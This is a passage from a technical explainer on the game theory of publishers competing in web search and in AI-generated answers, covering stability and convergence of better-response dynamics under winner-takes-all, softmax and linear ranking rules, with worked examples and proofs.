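4. Otherwise, the program picks a publisher from the list at random and makes that publisher's most profitable move, choosing at random if several are equally good. It then returns to line 2.
5. If the publishers are still moving after 1,000 rounds, the run ends and counts as not converged.

Madmon and colleagues ran the program 500 times for each value of $\lambda$ they tested between 0 and 1, drawing the query and the initial documents uniformly at random. They also recorded the users' welfare, which is the expected relevance of the top-ranked document, where relevance is 1 minus the distance from the query. For runs that did not converge, they averaged welfare over the last 900 rounds. They used only two dimensions because the number of directions in $k$ dimensions, $3^k - 1$, grows exponentially with $k$.

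### Winner-takes-all ranking

The first rule, called the probability ranking principle, always ranks the document closest to the query first. If documents tie for closest, each has an equal chance of being ranked first. For a fixed set of documents, no other rule gives users a more relevant top result.

Under this rule, the game may have no pure equilibrium. Suppose two publishers both start at one corner of the cube, the query is at the opposite corner, and $\lambda$ is greater than 1/2. There are three cases:

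- One publisher is ahead. It can retreat slightly towards its initial document, which lowers its cost, and still be ahead.
- The publishers tie somewhere short of the query. Either can edge closer and raise its chance from 1/2 to 1.
- They tie exactly at the query. Each then earns $1/2 - \lambda$, which is negative, and could earn 0 by returning to its initial document.

The last case depends on the publishers being far from the query. In any game with two publishers, a tie at the query is an equilibrium if each publisher's penalty for moving there is at most 1/2. This condition holds in every simulated game with $\lambda$ up to 0.5, because distances never exceed 1. Even at $\lambda = 1$, it holds in at least 95% of randomly drawn games, since two random points in a unit square are more than 1 apart only 2.5% of the time.

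Most of the runs nevertheless failed to converge, so a lack of equilibria cannot be the main reason. Better responses can cycle even in a game with an equilibrium and no limits on movement. Suppose documents lie on a line, both publishers start at 0, the query is at 1 and $\lambda = 0.4$. The following moves form a cycle:

| Move | Publisher 1 | Publisher 2 | Mover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | – |
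| Publisher 2 gives up and goes home | 0.9 | 0 | 0.256 |
| Publisher 1 retreats but stays ahead | 0.1 | 0 | 0.320 |
| Publisher 2 overtakes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.744 |
| Publisher 1 overtakes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.680 |

From the starting point, publisher 2 could instead have jumped to the query, and publisher 1 could then have moved there too, after which neither would have moved again. The simulated publishers cannot do this, because their finite list of moves almost never lets them reach a randomly drawn query.

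The simulated runs resemble the cycle in the table, but the race is longer. The publishers overtake each other by the smallest possible margin, getting closer to the query, until one gives up and returns as near as it can to its initial document. The other then retreats too, and the race starts again. Madmon and colleagues say that a publisher gives up either because no available step would put it ahead or because the distance penalty for getting ahead would be too large. The second reason cannot apply in these simulations because $\lambda$ and all distances are at most 1, so a publisher earns at least 0 if it wins outright and at most 0 if it loses.

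Relevance peaks during each race, but the publishers do not stay near the query. As a result, users do worse in the long run than they would under some rules that do not always rank the most relevant document first.

### Softmax ranking

The second rule gives every document some chance of coming first:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta d(x_i, x^*)}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\beta d(x_j, x^*)}}.$$

A larger $\beta$ brings this softmax rule closer to winner-takes-all. With two publishers and $\beta = 1$, even a document exactly at the query has at most a 73% chance of ranking first.

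Softmax ranking does not give the game an exact potential. Suppose there are two publishers, and publisher 1 moves, then publisher 2 moves, and then each moves back in the same order. If there were an exact potential, the movers' gains over these four moves would add up to zero. The costs cancel because each publisher returns to where it started. Since one publisher's chance of ranking first is 1 minus the other's, the rest cancels only if publisher 1's move changes its chance by the same amount wherever publisher 2 is. Under softmax, that change depends on publisher 2's position. Madmon and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of publishers. Among rules that give each document a chance proportional to a smooth, positive score based on its distance from the query, only the rule that gives every document an equal chance always produces an exact potential.

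A game without an exact potential can still have the finite improvement property, but Madmon and colleagues found a softmax game, with $\beta = 5$ and $\lambda = 1$, that lacks it because four better responses form a cycle. Publisher 1 moves down and later back up, and publisher 2 moves along a diagonal and back, each time by the smallest available step, 1/64. With distance defined as in the simulations, the gains range from about 4 to 23 millionths, all above the simulations' threshold of 1 millionth. A threshold of 100 millionths would rule out all four moves.

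Every reported softmax run converged, including those with $\beta = 5$. This is compatible with the existence of the cycle, because a run may never enter it or may leave it by another move. Even if all 500 runs at one setting converge, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

With $\beta$ at 5 or 10, softmax also gave users more relevant results over the long run than winner-takes-all did. The publishers did worse than with a smaller $\beta$, because they settled farther from their initial documents.

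### Linear ranking

The third rule compares a document's distance from the query with the average distance of its competitors:

$$r_i(x) = \frac1n + a\left(\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} d(x_j, x^*) - d(x_i, x^*)\right), \qquad 0 < a \le \frac1n.$$

The upper limit on the slope $a$ keeps every chance from falling below zero. When publisher $i$ moves, only two terms of its utility change, $-a\,d(x_i,x^*)$ and $-\lambda\,d(x_i,x_i^0)$, and neither depends on the other publishers. Adding up these terms for everyone gives an exact potential:

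$$\phi(x) = -\sum_i \big(a\, d(x_i, x^*) + \lambda\, d(x_i, x_i^0)\big).$$

Every sequence of epsilon-better responses therefore ends. With two publishers, $a = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the potential's range is at most 2. Dividing this by the threshold gives a limit of two million moves, though the simulated publishers needed only a few.

To find the equilibrium for $a = 1/n$ and squared distance, set the gradient of $\phi$ with respect to $x_i$ to zero:

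$$\frac{1}{n}(x_i - x^*) + \lambda (x_i - x_i^0) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_i = \frac{x^* + \lambda n\, x_i^0}{1 + \lambda n}.$$

The potential is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum and the game's only equilibrium. With two publishers and $\lambda = 0.5$, each publisher ends up at the midpoint between the query and its initial document. This is its best choice whatever the other does, so the publishers are solving separate problems.

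But publishers have less incentive to be relevant as more of them compete, because the slope cannot exceed $1/n$. With ten publishers and $\lambda = 0.5$, each moves only one sixth of the way to the query. Madmon and colleagues prove that a search engine cannot avoid this by replacing the straight line with a curve. Among differentiable functions of the distance comparison in brackets, only linear ones always produce chances that add up to 1.

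| Ranking rule | Exact potential | Can better responses cycle? | Simulated runs with two publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | No | Yes | Most did not converge |
| Softmax | No | Yes | All converged |
| Linear | Yes | No | All converged |

### When publishers choose among topics

Better-response dynamics do converge under winner-takes-all ranking in an earlier model, from *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* by Omer Ben-Porat, Itay Rosenberg and Moshe Tennenholtz. Each publisher chooses one of $m$ topics instead of gradually adjusting a document, and the quality of its document on each topic is fixed in advance. Topic $k$ attracts a share $D(k)$ of users, all of whom go to the best document on that topic. If several documents tie for best, they split the users equally.

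Suppose three topics attract 50%, 30% and 20% of users. Publisher 1 has qualities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 on them, and publisher 2 has 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. If both write on the second topic, they tie and get 15% each. Publisher 2 can move to the first topic and get 50%, which leaves publisher 1 with 30%. Neither can then improve, since publisher 2 already has the largest topic, and publisher 1 would lose to publisher 2 on the first topic and get only 20% on the third.

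These games do not generally have an exact potential, but every improvement path ends. The proof assumes a cycle exists and derives a contradiction in two steps.

The first step shows that the best quality on each topic stays the same throughout the cycle. On the most popular topic, the best quality could fall only if the sole best publisher left, but that publisher already gets all the topic's users and could not do better elsewhere. The same then holds for the other topics, taken in order of popularity. Every move in the cycle must therefore be to a topic where the mover ties for best.

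For the second step, let $W_k$ be the smallest number of publishers that tie for best on topic $k$ at any point in the cycle. A publisher that joins them gets at most $D(k)/(W_k+1)$. At some point the number falls back to $W_k$, so a publisher leaves topic $k$ while getting exactly $D(k)/(W_k+1)$. It must get more on its new topic, $k'$, so

$$\frac{D(k)}{W_k+1} < \frac{D(k')}{W_{k'}+1}.$$

Applying the same argument to $k'$ gives a third topic with a still larger value, and so on. The values would have to rise forever, which is impossible with finitely many topics.

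Rules that share users in proportion to a score can cycle in this model. The 2018 paper proves this for any continuous scoring function that gives the highest quality more than twice the score of the lowest, which includes softmax. For a concrete case, suppose that the score is the quality itself and that topics A, B and C attract 51%, 25% and 24% of users. Four publishers have these qualities:

| | A | B | C |
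|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publisher 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Publisher 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Publisher 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Publisher 1 stays on A throughout. At the start, publishers 2 and 3 are also on A and publisher 4 is on B.

| Move | Mover's share before | Mover's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher 2 goes from A to B | 18.2% | 20% |
| Publisher 3 goes from A to C | 22.7% | 24% |
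| Publisher 4 goes from B to C | 5% | 19.2% |
| Publisher 2 goes from B to A | 25% | 25.5% |
| Publisher 3 goes from C to A | 4.8% | 14.6% |
| Publisher 4 goes from C to B | 24% | 25% |

After six moves, the publishers are back where they started. Under winner-takes-all, publisher 3 would not make the fifth move, because its quality of 0.8 would get it no users on topic A.

Different rules therefore work better in the two models. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the continuous game cycles because a publisher that is ahead can retreat to save costs, which lets its rival overtake it. When qualities are fixed, a publisher cannot retreat within a topic or move slightly ahead of a rival.

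### Adding documents instead of changing the rule

A search engine can also stabilise winner-takes-all ranking by adding documents of its own. In *On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025), each publisher divides one document among several queries, and the publisher that devotes the largest share of its document to a query wins it.

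Suppose two publishers compete for four queries, and each devotes half its document to each of two queries that the other ignores. Either can do better by keeping a little text on its own two queries and using the rest to win a third. Suppose the search engine then adds two fixed documents that together cover all four queries, with 0.4 of a document on each. A publisher now needs at least 0.4 to win any query, so it must use 0.8 to keep its own two. The remaining 0.2 is not enough to beat the other publisher's 0.5 on a third.

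Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz prove that the search engine never needs to add more documents than there are publishers for an equilibrium to exist. Best responses also converge under certain conditions, including that the engine sets the same, sufficiently high threshold for every query, and that a publisher with several equally good best responses chooses the one least harmful to whichever competitor it leaves worst off. Using different thresholds for different queries can reduce the number of added documents, but best responses may then cycle.

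### Rankings that reward variety

Search engines often try to avoid showing nearly identical results. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects stability. In its model, a query has several aspects, such as the price and colour of a phone, and each aspect is a point in the embedding space. The search engine fills its ranking one position at a time, scoring each remaining document by taking into account the documents already placed.

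One established method, xQuAD, favours documents that cover aspects missing from those ranked above them. If the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average, each publisher's best choice is to write exactly at the average, whatever the others do, so the game is stable but all the documents are the same. If the aspects are not symmetric, a game with three publishers may have no equilibrium. Another method, xMMR, favours documents that differ from those ranked above them. With two publishers, the game always has an equilibrium in which their documents differ, but with three it may have none.

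Reinman and colleagues propose scoring each document by the benefit users would get from it in the next position. In their model, this benefit is also the publisher's utility. An equilibrium then always exists, in which publisher 1 chooses the document with the highest possible score for first place, publisher 2 chooses the best document to follow it, and so on. Ties go to the publisher with the lower number.

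Reinman and colleagues tested two versions of this rule with the same simulation program, directions, step sizes and threshold as Madmon and colleagues. They ran each version 100 times for every combination of 2 to 10 publishers, 1 to 5 dimensions and 2 to 10 aspects, and all 40,500 runs of each version converged. They conclude that publishers can reach the equilibrium by a series of logical actions. The simulations show only that publishers reach a point where no move on the list helps them. Under these rules too, losing a position can cause a sudden drop in utility, so a publisher may be stuck behind a competitor that it could overtake with a move not on the list.

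### How close to a best response a stopped publisher is

When utility is smooth, a failed step limits how steep the publisher's utility can be. Suppose a run has stopped, and consider one publisher whose document $x$ is at least $s$ away from the edges of the cube. Let $v$ be its utility as a function of its own document, with the other documents fixed. Suppose also that the second derivative of $v$ along each coordinate is never more than $L$ in size. This limits how quickly the slope can change, so a step of $s$ up coordinate $j$ gains at least

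$$s\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j}(x) - \frac{L s^2}{2}.$$

Since the run has stopped, the step gains no more than $\varepsilon$. The same is true of the step down, for which the derivative has the opposite sign. Dividing by $s$ gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{s} + \frac{L s}{2}.$$

The first term allows for gains that are too small to count, and the second for steps that overshoot.

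In the linear example with two publishers and $\lambda = 0.5$, the utility is a constant minus half the squared distance from the midpoint, so $L = 1$. The smallest step is $1/64$ and the threshold is $10^{-6}$, so the bound on each partial derivative is $0.00006 + 0.0078$, or about 0.008. The size of each partial derivative equals the distance from the midpoint along that coordinate, so a publisher that stops is within about 0.008 of the midpoint in each coordinate.

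Suppose, for example, that a publisher's initial document is at $(0.2, 0.2)$ and the query is at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The midpoint is $(0.5, 0.4)$. The publisher makes these moves:

| Move | Document after the move | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 along the diagonal | (0.3768, 0.3768) | 0.0571 |
| 1/8 to the right | (0.5018, 0.3768) | 0.0076 |
| 1/64 up | (0.5018, 0.3924) | 0.0002 |

It is now 0.0076 too low, and another step of 1/64 up would overshoot by slightly more than that. No other move helps, so the publisher stops. It could still gain 0.00003, 30 times the threshold, by going straight to the midpoint. The run has reached a restricted equilibrium with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, but not a true epsilon-equilibrium with that value.

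Lowering the threshold would hardly improve the bound, because nearly all of it comes from the step size. With the threshold fixed at $10^{-6}$, shrinking the step improves the bound only until the step reaches about 0.0014, where the bound is also about 0.0014. Below that, too many worthwhile moves gain less than the threshold. For the bound to approach zero, the threshold must shrink faster than the step.

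Engineers use the same idea to optimise functions whose derivatives they cannot compute. In direct search, a program tries steps in several directions from its current point, moves if one of them brings enough improvement, and otherwise shortens the step and tries again. Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods*, give a bound on the length of the whole gradient after a failed round:

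$$\|\nabla v(x)\| \le \frac{1}{\tau}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{s} + \frac{L s}{2}\right).$$

Here all directions have length 1, and $L$ limits how quickly the whole gradient can change. The number $\tau$ is the cosine of the largest angle that any direction can make with the nearest direction on the list. With only the four coordinate directions, that angle is 45 degrees and $\tau$ is about 0.71. Adding the diagonals reduces the angle to 22.5 degrees and raises $\tau$ to about 0.92, so in the linear example the gradient's length is at most 0.0085.

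Direct search reaches points where the gradient is as small as desired because it keeps shortening its steps, but the simulated publishers never take steps shorter than 1/64. Direct search also optimises a single function, while each publisher's utility changes when others move. The bound still applies to each publisher once everyone has stopped, but it does not show that they will stop.

A small gradient guarantees that the publisher is close to a best response only if its utility is concave in its own document. The utility is concave under the linear rule with squared distance. Under softmax with a large $\beta$, a publisher could be at a local maximum with a better document farther away. Trying steps of up to length 1 makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

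### False stops at a kink

The bound does not apply where utility has a kink, because the slope there changes abruptly. A publisher may then stop far from its best document, however small its steps. Suppose a single agent chooses both $x$ and $y$ and has the utility

$$v(x,y) = -|x-y| - 0.1\,|x+y|.$$

The best point is $(0,0)$, where utility is 0. At $(0.5, 0.5)$ it is $-0.1$. If the agent reduces $x$ by a small amount $t$, the first term falls by $t$ and the second rises by only $0.1t$, so utility falls by $0.9t$. Increasing $x$ lowers utility even more, and the same is true of $y$. An agent that can change only one coordinate at a time therefore cannot improve from this point. A diagonal step towards $(0,0)$ raises utility because it leaves the first term at zero.

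If two players shared this utility and each controlled one coordinate, $(0.5, 0.5)$ would be a true Nash equilibrium, since neither could improve alone. With a single agent it is only a restricted equilibrium, because the agent could change both coordinates together.

Adding the diagonals to the list solves the problem only for kinks that run along a diagonal. If we rotate the example by 22.5 degrees, the ridge lies halfway between two of the eight directions. A short step in either of those two directions loses about four times as much by leaving the ridge as it gains by moving along it. With this utility, an agent would need 32 evenly spaced directions to be sure of finding an improvement at any rotation. Dzahini and colleagues explain that direct-search methods for functions with kinks instead keep changing the directions they try, so that over time these directions come arbitrarily close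 to every possible direction.

The publishers' game has a kink of this kind if cost depends on ordinary distance instead of squared distance. Under the linear rule with $a = 1/n$, Madmon and colleagues prove that each publisher should then go all the way to the query if $\lambda n < 1$ and stay at its initial document if $\lambda n > 1$. Take two publishers and $\lambda = 0.48$, so both should go to the query. A step of length $s$ at an angle $\theta$ to the direct route brings a publisher at most $s\cos\theta$ closer to the query, so starting from its initial document the publisher gains at most

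$$\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{2} - 0.48\right).$$

This is negative if $\theta$ is more than about 16 degrees. The nearest of the eight directions can be up to 22.5 degrees off, so some publishers never leave their initial documents, even though they would do best at the query. If the query is at a straight-line distance of 0.5, such a publisher misses a gain of 0.007, which is 7,000 times the simulation's threshold.

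### Coarse steps can hide instability

Publishers can miss much larger gains at false stops under winner-takes-all ranking, where utility jumps when one publisher overtakes another. Suppose the query is at $(0.5, 0.5)$ and publisher 1's initial document is at $(0.5, 0.53)$. Publisher 2 starts at $(0.1, 0.3)$ and must land within 0.03 of the query to get ahead. Its direct route to the query lies between two of the eight directions, and no listed move brings it closer than 0.16. Any step that falls short incurs a penalty without improving its rank, so publisher 2 stays where it is. Publisher 1 already has the highest possible utility, 1. The run ends in the first round and counts as converged, although with $\lambda = 0.5$ publisher 2 could raise its utility from 0 to 0.95 by jumping to the query.

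Madmon and colleagues report that about 99.5% of winner-takes-all runs either stop this way in the first round or keep cycling. They attribute the few later stops to the minimum step size as well. The share of runs that converge under this rule therefore mostly measures how often the trailing publisher starts out unable to overtake, and is weak evidence about the game's stability.

Coarse steps can have the same effect on prices. Wadhwa, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Price equilibria with positive margins in loyal-strategic markets with discrete prices*, model two manufacturers whose prices must be multiples of a fixed amount. Each has some loyal customers, and the customers who shop around all buy from the cheaper manufacturer or split evenly if the prices are equal. Best responses reach an equilibrium when prices change in steps of 5 or 0.8. With steps of 0.02 the game has no equilibrium,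 and best responses cycle. A manufacturer that undercuts its rival gets all the customers who shop around but earns less on each sale. If the smallest possible price cut is large, the loss can outweigh the gain, and the manufacturers keep their prices where they are. If it is tiny, undercutting is nearly always worthwhile until prices are so low that one manufacturer earns more by raising its price and selling only to its loyal customers.

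Restricting players to a finite set of actions does not always distort the outcome. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models firms competing to hire workers and shows that best responses always end at an equilibrium when the firms choose from a discrete set of options. With a fine enough grid of options, that equilibrium is as close as desired to an equilibrium of the original continuous game.

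False stops would be easy to detect for the publishers. Madmon and colleagues prove that under all three ranking rules, any document off the straight line between a publisher's initial document and the query is worse for that publisher than the nearest point on the line. The program would therefore need to search only that line for a better document at the end of each run, however many dimensions the embedding has.

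## Sources competing to be cited in AI-generated answers

A search engine compares every page with the same query, so one publisher's edit does not change what the others have to match. AI search tools instead write an answer from several documents and cite some of them. A publisher that rewrites its document may change the answer, and therefore what the other publishers have to match. Dekel and colleagues study how this affects stability.

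### The generative publishers' game

As in the web search model, each of $n$ publishers chooses a document $x_i$ in a cube, has an initial document $x_i^0$ and pays a cost for leaving it. The user's question is a point $x^*$. The platform finds the $k$ documents nearest the question, averages them, and mixes the average with its own knowledge, a point $z$ that represents its estimate of what the user wants. If $K(x)$ is the set of those $k$ documents, the answer is

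$$y(x) = \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{j \in K(x)} x_j + (1-\alpha)\,z.$$

The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the answer depends on the publishers. Utility has the same form as in web search, with the chance of a citation in place of the chance of ranking first:

$$u_i(x) = r_i(x) - \lambda_i\, d(x_i, x_i^0).$$

Dekel and colleagues examine the same three rules as before, winner-takes-all, softmax and linear, but distances now run to the answer $y(x)$ instead of the query. Under the linear rule,

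$$r_i(x) = \frac1n + m\,\nu_i(x), \qquad \nu_i(x) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} d(x_j, y(x)) - d(x_i, y(x)),$$

where the slope $m$ is at most $1/n$. The quantity $\nu_i$ is the publisher's relative relevance, which is positive if its document is closer to the answer than its competitors' documents are on average.

Suppose that three documents on a line are at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and that the answer is their average, 0.5. Publisher 3 moves its document from 0.9 to 0.6, which shifts the answer to 0.4. Publisher 2's unchanged document now matches the answer exactly, but its chance of being cited falls from 37.2% to 34.7% because the other two documents are now much closer to the answer too. Publisher 3's chance rises from 29.7% to 32.7%.

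When the query is fixed, a publisher's move under the linear rule changes its own chance by the same amount wherever the other publishers are. This independence is why the search game has a simple potential. In this game, the independence holds only if $\alpha = 0$, in which case the answer is always $z$.

### A potential when the platform uses every document

The main theorem of Dekel and colleagues says that the linear rule still produces an exact potential if the platform uses all the documents, so that $k = n$. With the same squared distance as in the web search simulations, the potential is

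$$\Psi(x) = -(1-\alpha)m\sum_i d(x_i,z) \;-\; \frac{\alpha m(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(x_i,x_j) \;-\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, d(x_i,x_i^0).$$

The first term rises as documents get closer to the platform's own knowledge. The second rises as documents get closer to one another, since the answer depends on their average. The third rises as publishers return to their initial documents.

To prove the theorem, fix everyone's document except $x_i$ and write the answer as $\frac{\alpha}{n}x_i + h$, where $h$ collects everything publisher $i$ does not control. In one dimension, substituting this into $\nu_i$ and expanding the squares gives

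$$\nu_i(x) = C - \Big(1-\frac{2\alpha}{n}\Big)x_i^2 + \frac{2\alpha(n-2)}{n(n-1)}\,x_i\sum_{j\ne i}x_j + 2(1-\alpha)\,x_i z,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $x_i$. Expanding the first two terms of $\Psi$ gives the same expression multiplied by $m$, apart from another constant. The cost of publisher $i$ appears in both $u_i$ and $\Psi$, so any move by publisher $i$ changes the two by the same amount.

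In the example with three documents, publisher 3's relative relevance rises from −0.11 to −0.02. The move reduces the sum of squared distances between pairs of documents from 0.78 to 0.24. Multiplying this reduction by $(n-2)/(n(n-1)) = 1/6$ gives 0.09, the same as the rise in relative relevance.

Because the game has a bounded exact potential, every sequence of epsilon-better responses ends. The potential is also continuous, so it has a maximum, and any strategy profile that attains it is a pure Nash equilibrium.

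The question $x^*$ does not appear in the potential. When the platform uses every document, the question no longer determines which ones it selects, so it can influence publishers only through $z$. If $\alpha = 1$, even that influence disappears. Setting the gradient of $\Psi$ to zero, with the same $\lambda$ for everyone, then gives

$$x_i = \frac{c\,\bar{x}^0 + \lambda x_i^0}{c+\lambda}, \qquad c = \frac{m(n-2)}{n-1},$$

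where $\bar{x}^0$ is the average of the initial documents. With five publishers, $m = 1/5$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, each publisher moves 23% of the way towards that average. The average itself does not change, so the platform ends up giving the answer it would have given if nobody had edited anything. With two publishers, $c$ is zero and nobody moves at all, because an answer halfway between two documents is always equally close to both.

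### Why leaving documents out destroys the potential

Most AI search tools draw on only a few of the available documents, which corresponds to $k < n$. The linear rule then no longer guarantees a potential. Monderer and Shapley's test for smooth games shows why. If an exact potential $P$ exists, the slope of each player's utility in their own action equals the slope of $P$ in that action. Differentiating again, with respect to another player's action, must therefore give the same result for both players:

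$$\frac{\partial^2 u_i}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial^2 u_j}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

Take documents on a line and $\alpha = 1$, and compare publisher 1, whose document the platform uses, with publisher $o$, whose document it leaves out. Publisher 1's move shifts the answer by $1/k$ of the distance moved, while a small move by publisher $o$ does not shift it. The only distance that depends on both moves is the one between publisher $o$ and the answer. It enters publisher 1's relative relevance with weight $1/(n-1)$ and publisher $o$'s with weight $-1$, which leads to

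$$\frac{\partial^2 u_1}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_o} = -\frac{2m}{k(n-1)}, \qquad \frac{\partial^2 u_o}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_o} = \frac{2m}{k}.$$

With three publishers, $k = 2$ and $m = 1/3$, these are $-1/6$ and $1/3$.

The signs are opposite because the two publishers have opposed interests, much like the players in matching pennies. Publisher $o$ wants to be where the answer is, and publisher 1 benefits from moving the answer away from publisher $o$. When $k = n$, every publisher influences the answer in the same way, and the two derivatives are equal.

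### A cycle of eight moves

Dekel and colleagues give an example in which this conflict produces a cycle. Three publishers each have an initial document at 0.5, which is also the question's position. The answer is the average of the two documents nearest 0.5, the slope is $1/3$ and $\lambda$ is 0.001. Play starts with documents at 0, 0.2 and 0.2, so the answer is 0.2.

| Mover | Documents after the move | Answer | Rise in mover's relative relevance |
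|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher 2 | 0, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 | 1/50 |
| Publisher 2 | 0, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/50 |
| Publisher 2 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1/50 |
| Publisher 3 | 0, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 2/25 |
| Publisher 1 | 1, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1/5 |
| Publisher 2 | 1, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 9/50 |
| Publisher 3 | 1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 2/25 |
| Publisher 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 3/5 |

Before the first move, the squared distances from the answer are 0.04, 0 and 0, so publisher 2's relative relevance is $0.04/2 - 0 = 0.02$. After the move, they are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01, so its relative relevance is $0.10/2 - 0.01 = 0.04$. The increase is 0.02, or 1/50. The same calculation gives the other rows.

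A mover's chance of being cited rises by a third of the amount in the last column, and cost changes by at most 0.00008. The smallest gain in utility is about 0.0066. The gains over the whole cycle add up to 0.4, whereas in an exact potential game they would add up to zero.

Publisher 1 is always the farthest from the question, so the platform never uses its document. Publishers 2 and 3 move the answer up, away from publisher 1, until publisher 1 jumps to the other end. Publishers 2 and 3 then move the answer back down. The platform always uses the same two documents, so the cycle does not depend on sudden changes in which documents it selects.

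Play in this game does not have to cycle, however. The game has an equilibrium with all three documents at 0.5, and publishers who start from their initial documents would stay there. Publishers could also leave the cycle after the seventh move if publisher 1 went to 0.5 instead of 0. Publishers 2 and 3 could then follow one at a time, each gaining by the move. The cycle also breaks once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/12, because the third move in the table is then no longer an improvement. The example disproves a general guarantee of convergence but does not show how often play fails to converge.

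### Softmax can cycle even with every document

Under softmax, there are always some choices of initial documents for which the game has no exact potential, whether or not the platform uses every document. Dekel and colleagues also construct cycles for large values of $\beta$.

Suppose $k = n = 3$, $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 20$. Publisher 1's initial document is at 1, and the others' are at 0. Publisher 2 stays at 0 throughout. Publisher 1 starts at 0.4 and publisher 3 at 0.

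1. Publisher 1 returns to 1, saving more in cost than it loses in citations, and gains 0.034.
2. The answer has moved up to 1/3, so publisher 3 moves to 0.4 and gains 0.403.
3. Publisher 1, now far from the answer, moves back to 0.4 and gains 0.243.
4. Publisher 3 returns to 0, which saves 0.08 in cost without changing its chance of a citation.

The documents are then back where they started. The convergence guarantee for $k = n$ therefore belongs to the linear rule alone.

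### Documents that converge while play never ends

Under winner-takes-all, a publisher can often win by moving its document to the average of the others. If the answer is the average of all the documents, the publisher's document then matches it exactly, because adding a document at the average of the others doesn't change that average.

Dekel and colleagues use this fact to build a sequence of moves that never ends. Three publishers each have an initial document at 0.5, with $\lambda = 1$, and the answer is the average of their documents. The publishers start play at, for example, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and take turns moving to the midpoint of the other two.

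| Mover | Documents after the move | Distance moved | Mover's gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher 1 | 0.65, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.978 |
| Publisher 2 | 0.65, 0.675, 0.7 | 0.075 | 0.979 |
| Publisher 3 | 0.65, 0.675, 0.6625 | 0.0375 | 1.014 |
| Publisher 1 | 0.66875, 0.675, 0.6625 | 0.01875 | 0.994 |

Each move covers half the distance of the one before, and all three documents approach 2/3. The gains do not shrink, because each move transfers the only chance of a citation from another publisher to the mover. The penalty for moving is small because the documents stay close to 0.5. For every starting profile in the family that Dekel and colleagues consider, the mover gains more than 0.75 each time, so play would continue even if publishers ignored gains below 0.75.

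The three documents approach a Nash equilibrium, even though at every step some publisher can still gain more than 0.75 by moving. In the limit, all three are at 2/3, and each publisher has a one-third chance of a citation and a penalty of about 0.028. Any publisher that moved away alone would end up twice as far from the new answer as the others and lose its chance of a citation.

This can happen because, under winner-takes-all, an arbitrarily small edit can transfer the whole prize. It could not happen if utilities were continuous, because the gain from a move would shrink to zero along with the distance moved. A researcher who measured only how much the documents were changing would conclude that this market was settling down, even though a better response exists at every step.

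Some winner-takes-all games have no equilibrium. Suppose that one publisher's initial document is at 1 and four others' are at 0, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and the answer again the average. Dekel and colleagues show that an equilibrium would require all five documents to be the same, which would give each publisher a 20% chance of a citation. But at 0.5 each publisher's penalty for moving from its initial document would be 0.225, and at any other shared point at least one publisher's penalty would be larger. At least one publisher would therefore always lose more than the 0.2 it expects to gain from a citation, and would do better by returning to its initial document.

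### How often simulated publishers settle

Dekel and colleagues simulated five publishers with two-dimensional documents, using the program, steps, threshold and convergence test from the web search study. They ran 500 simulations per setting with $\lambda = 0.5$, and drew the question and the initial documents at random. They used $\beta = 1$ for softmax and the largest possible slope for the linear rule.

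| Rule | Platform uses all five documents | Platform uses fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | Almost no runs converged | Almost no runs converged |
| Softmax | All converged | Some failed, but fewer as $k$ rose |
| Linear | All converged | Some failed, but fewer as $k$ rose |

The midpoint sequence cannot explain the winner-takes-all failures in these runs. Its fifth move would cover less than 0.01, but the simulated publishers cannot take a step shorter than 1/64, or about 0.016, so they must have kept moving in some other way.

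Dekel and colleagues suggest that convergence improves with $k$ because utility then has fewer jumps. A jump can occur when a tiny edit brings a document that had just missed the set the platform uses into that set, changing the whole answer. Jumps probably matter, but the cycle of eight moves would remain without them.

When the platform used all the documents, the weight $\alpha$ had little effect on the share of runs that converged or how quickly they converged. Giving publishers more influence over the answer therefore did not make the simulated market less stable. The number of rounds rose roughly in proportion to the number of publishers, which ranged from 2 to 10. It also rose with the number of dimensions and fell as $\lambda$ increased, since a larger penalty for changes gives publishers less reason to make them.

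Softmax runs settled faster than linear ones. One likely reason is that softmax with $\beta = 1$ gives publishers weaker incentives. When five publishers are equally close to the answer, moving slightly closer raises a publisher's chance of being cited only 80% as much as under the linear rule.

All the softmax runs with $k = n$ converged, but Dekel and colleagues tested values of $\beta$ only up to 2. The softmax cycle above has $\beta = 20$, so these runs provide no evidence about the range in which it occurs.

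### Unstable rules can serve users better

Dekel and colleagues measure three kinds of welfare: the publishers' total utility, the relevance of the answer, and the relevance of the cited documents.

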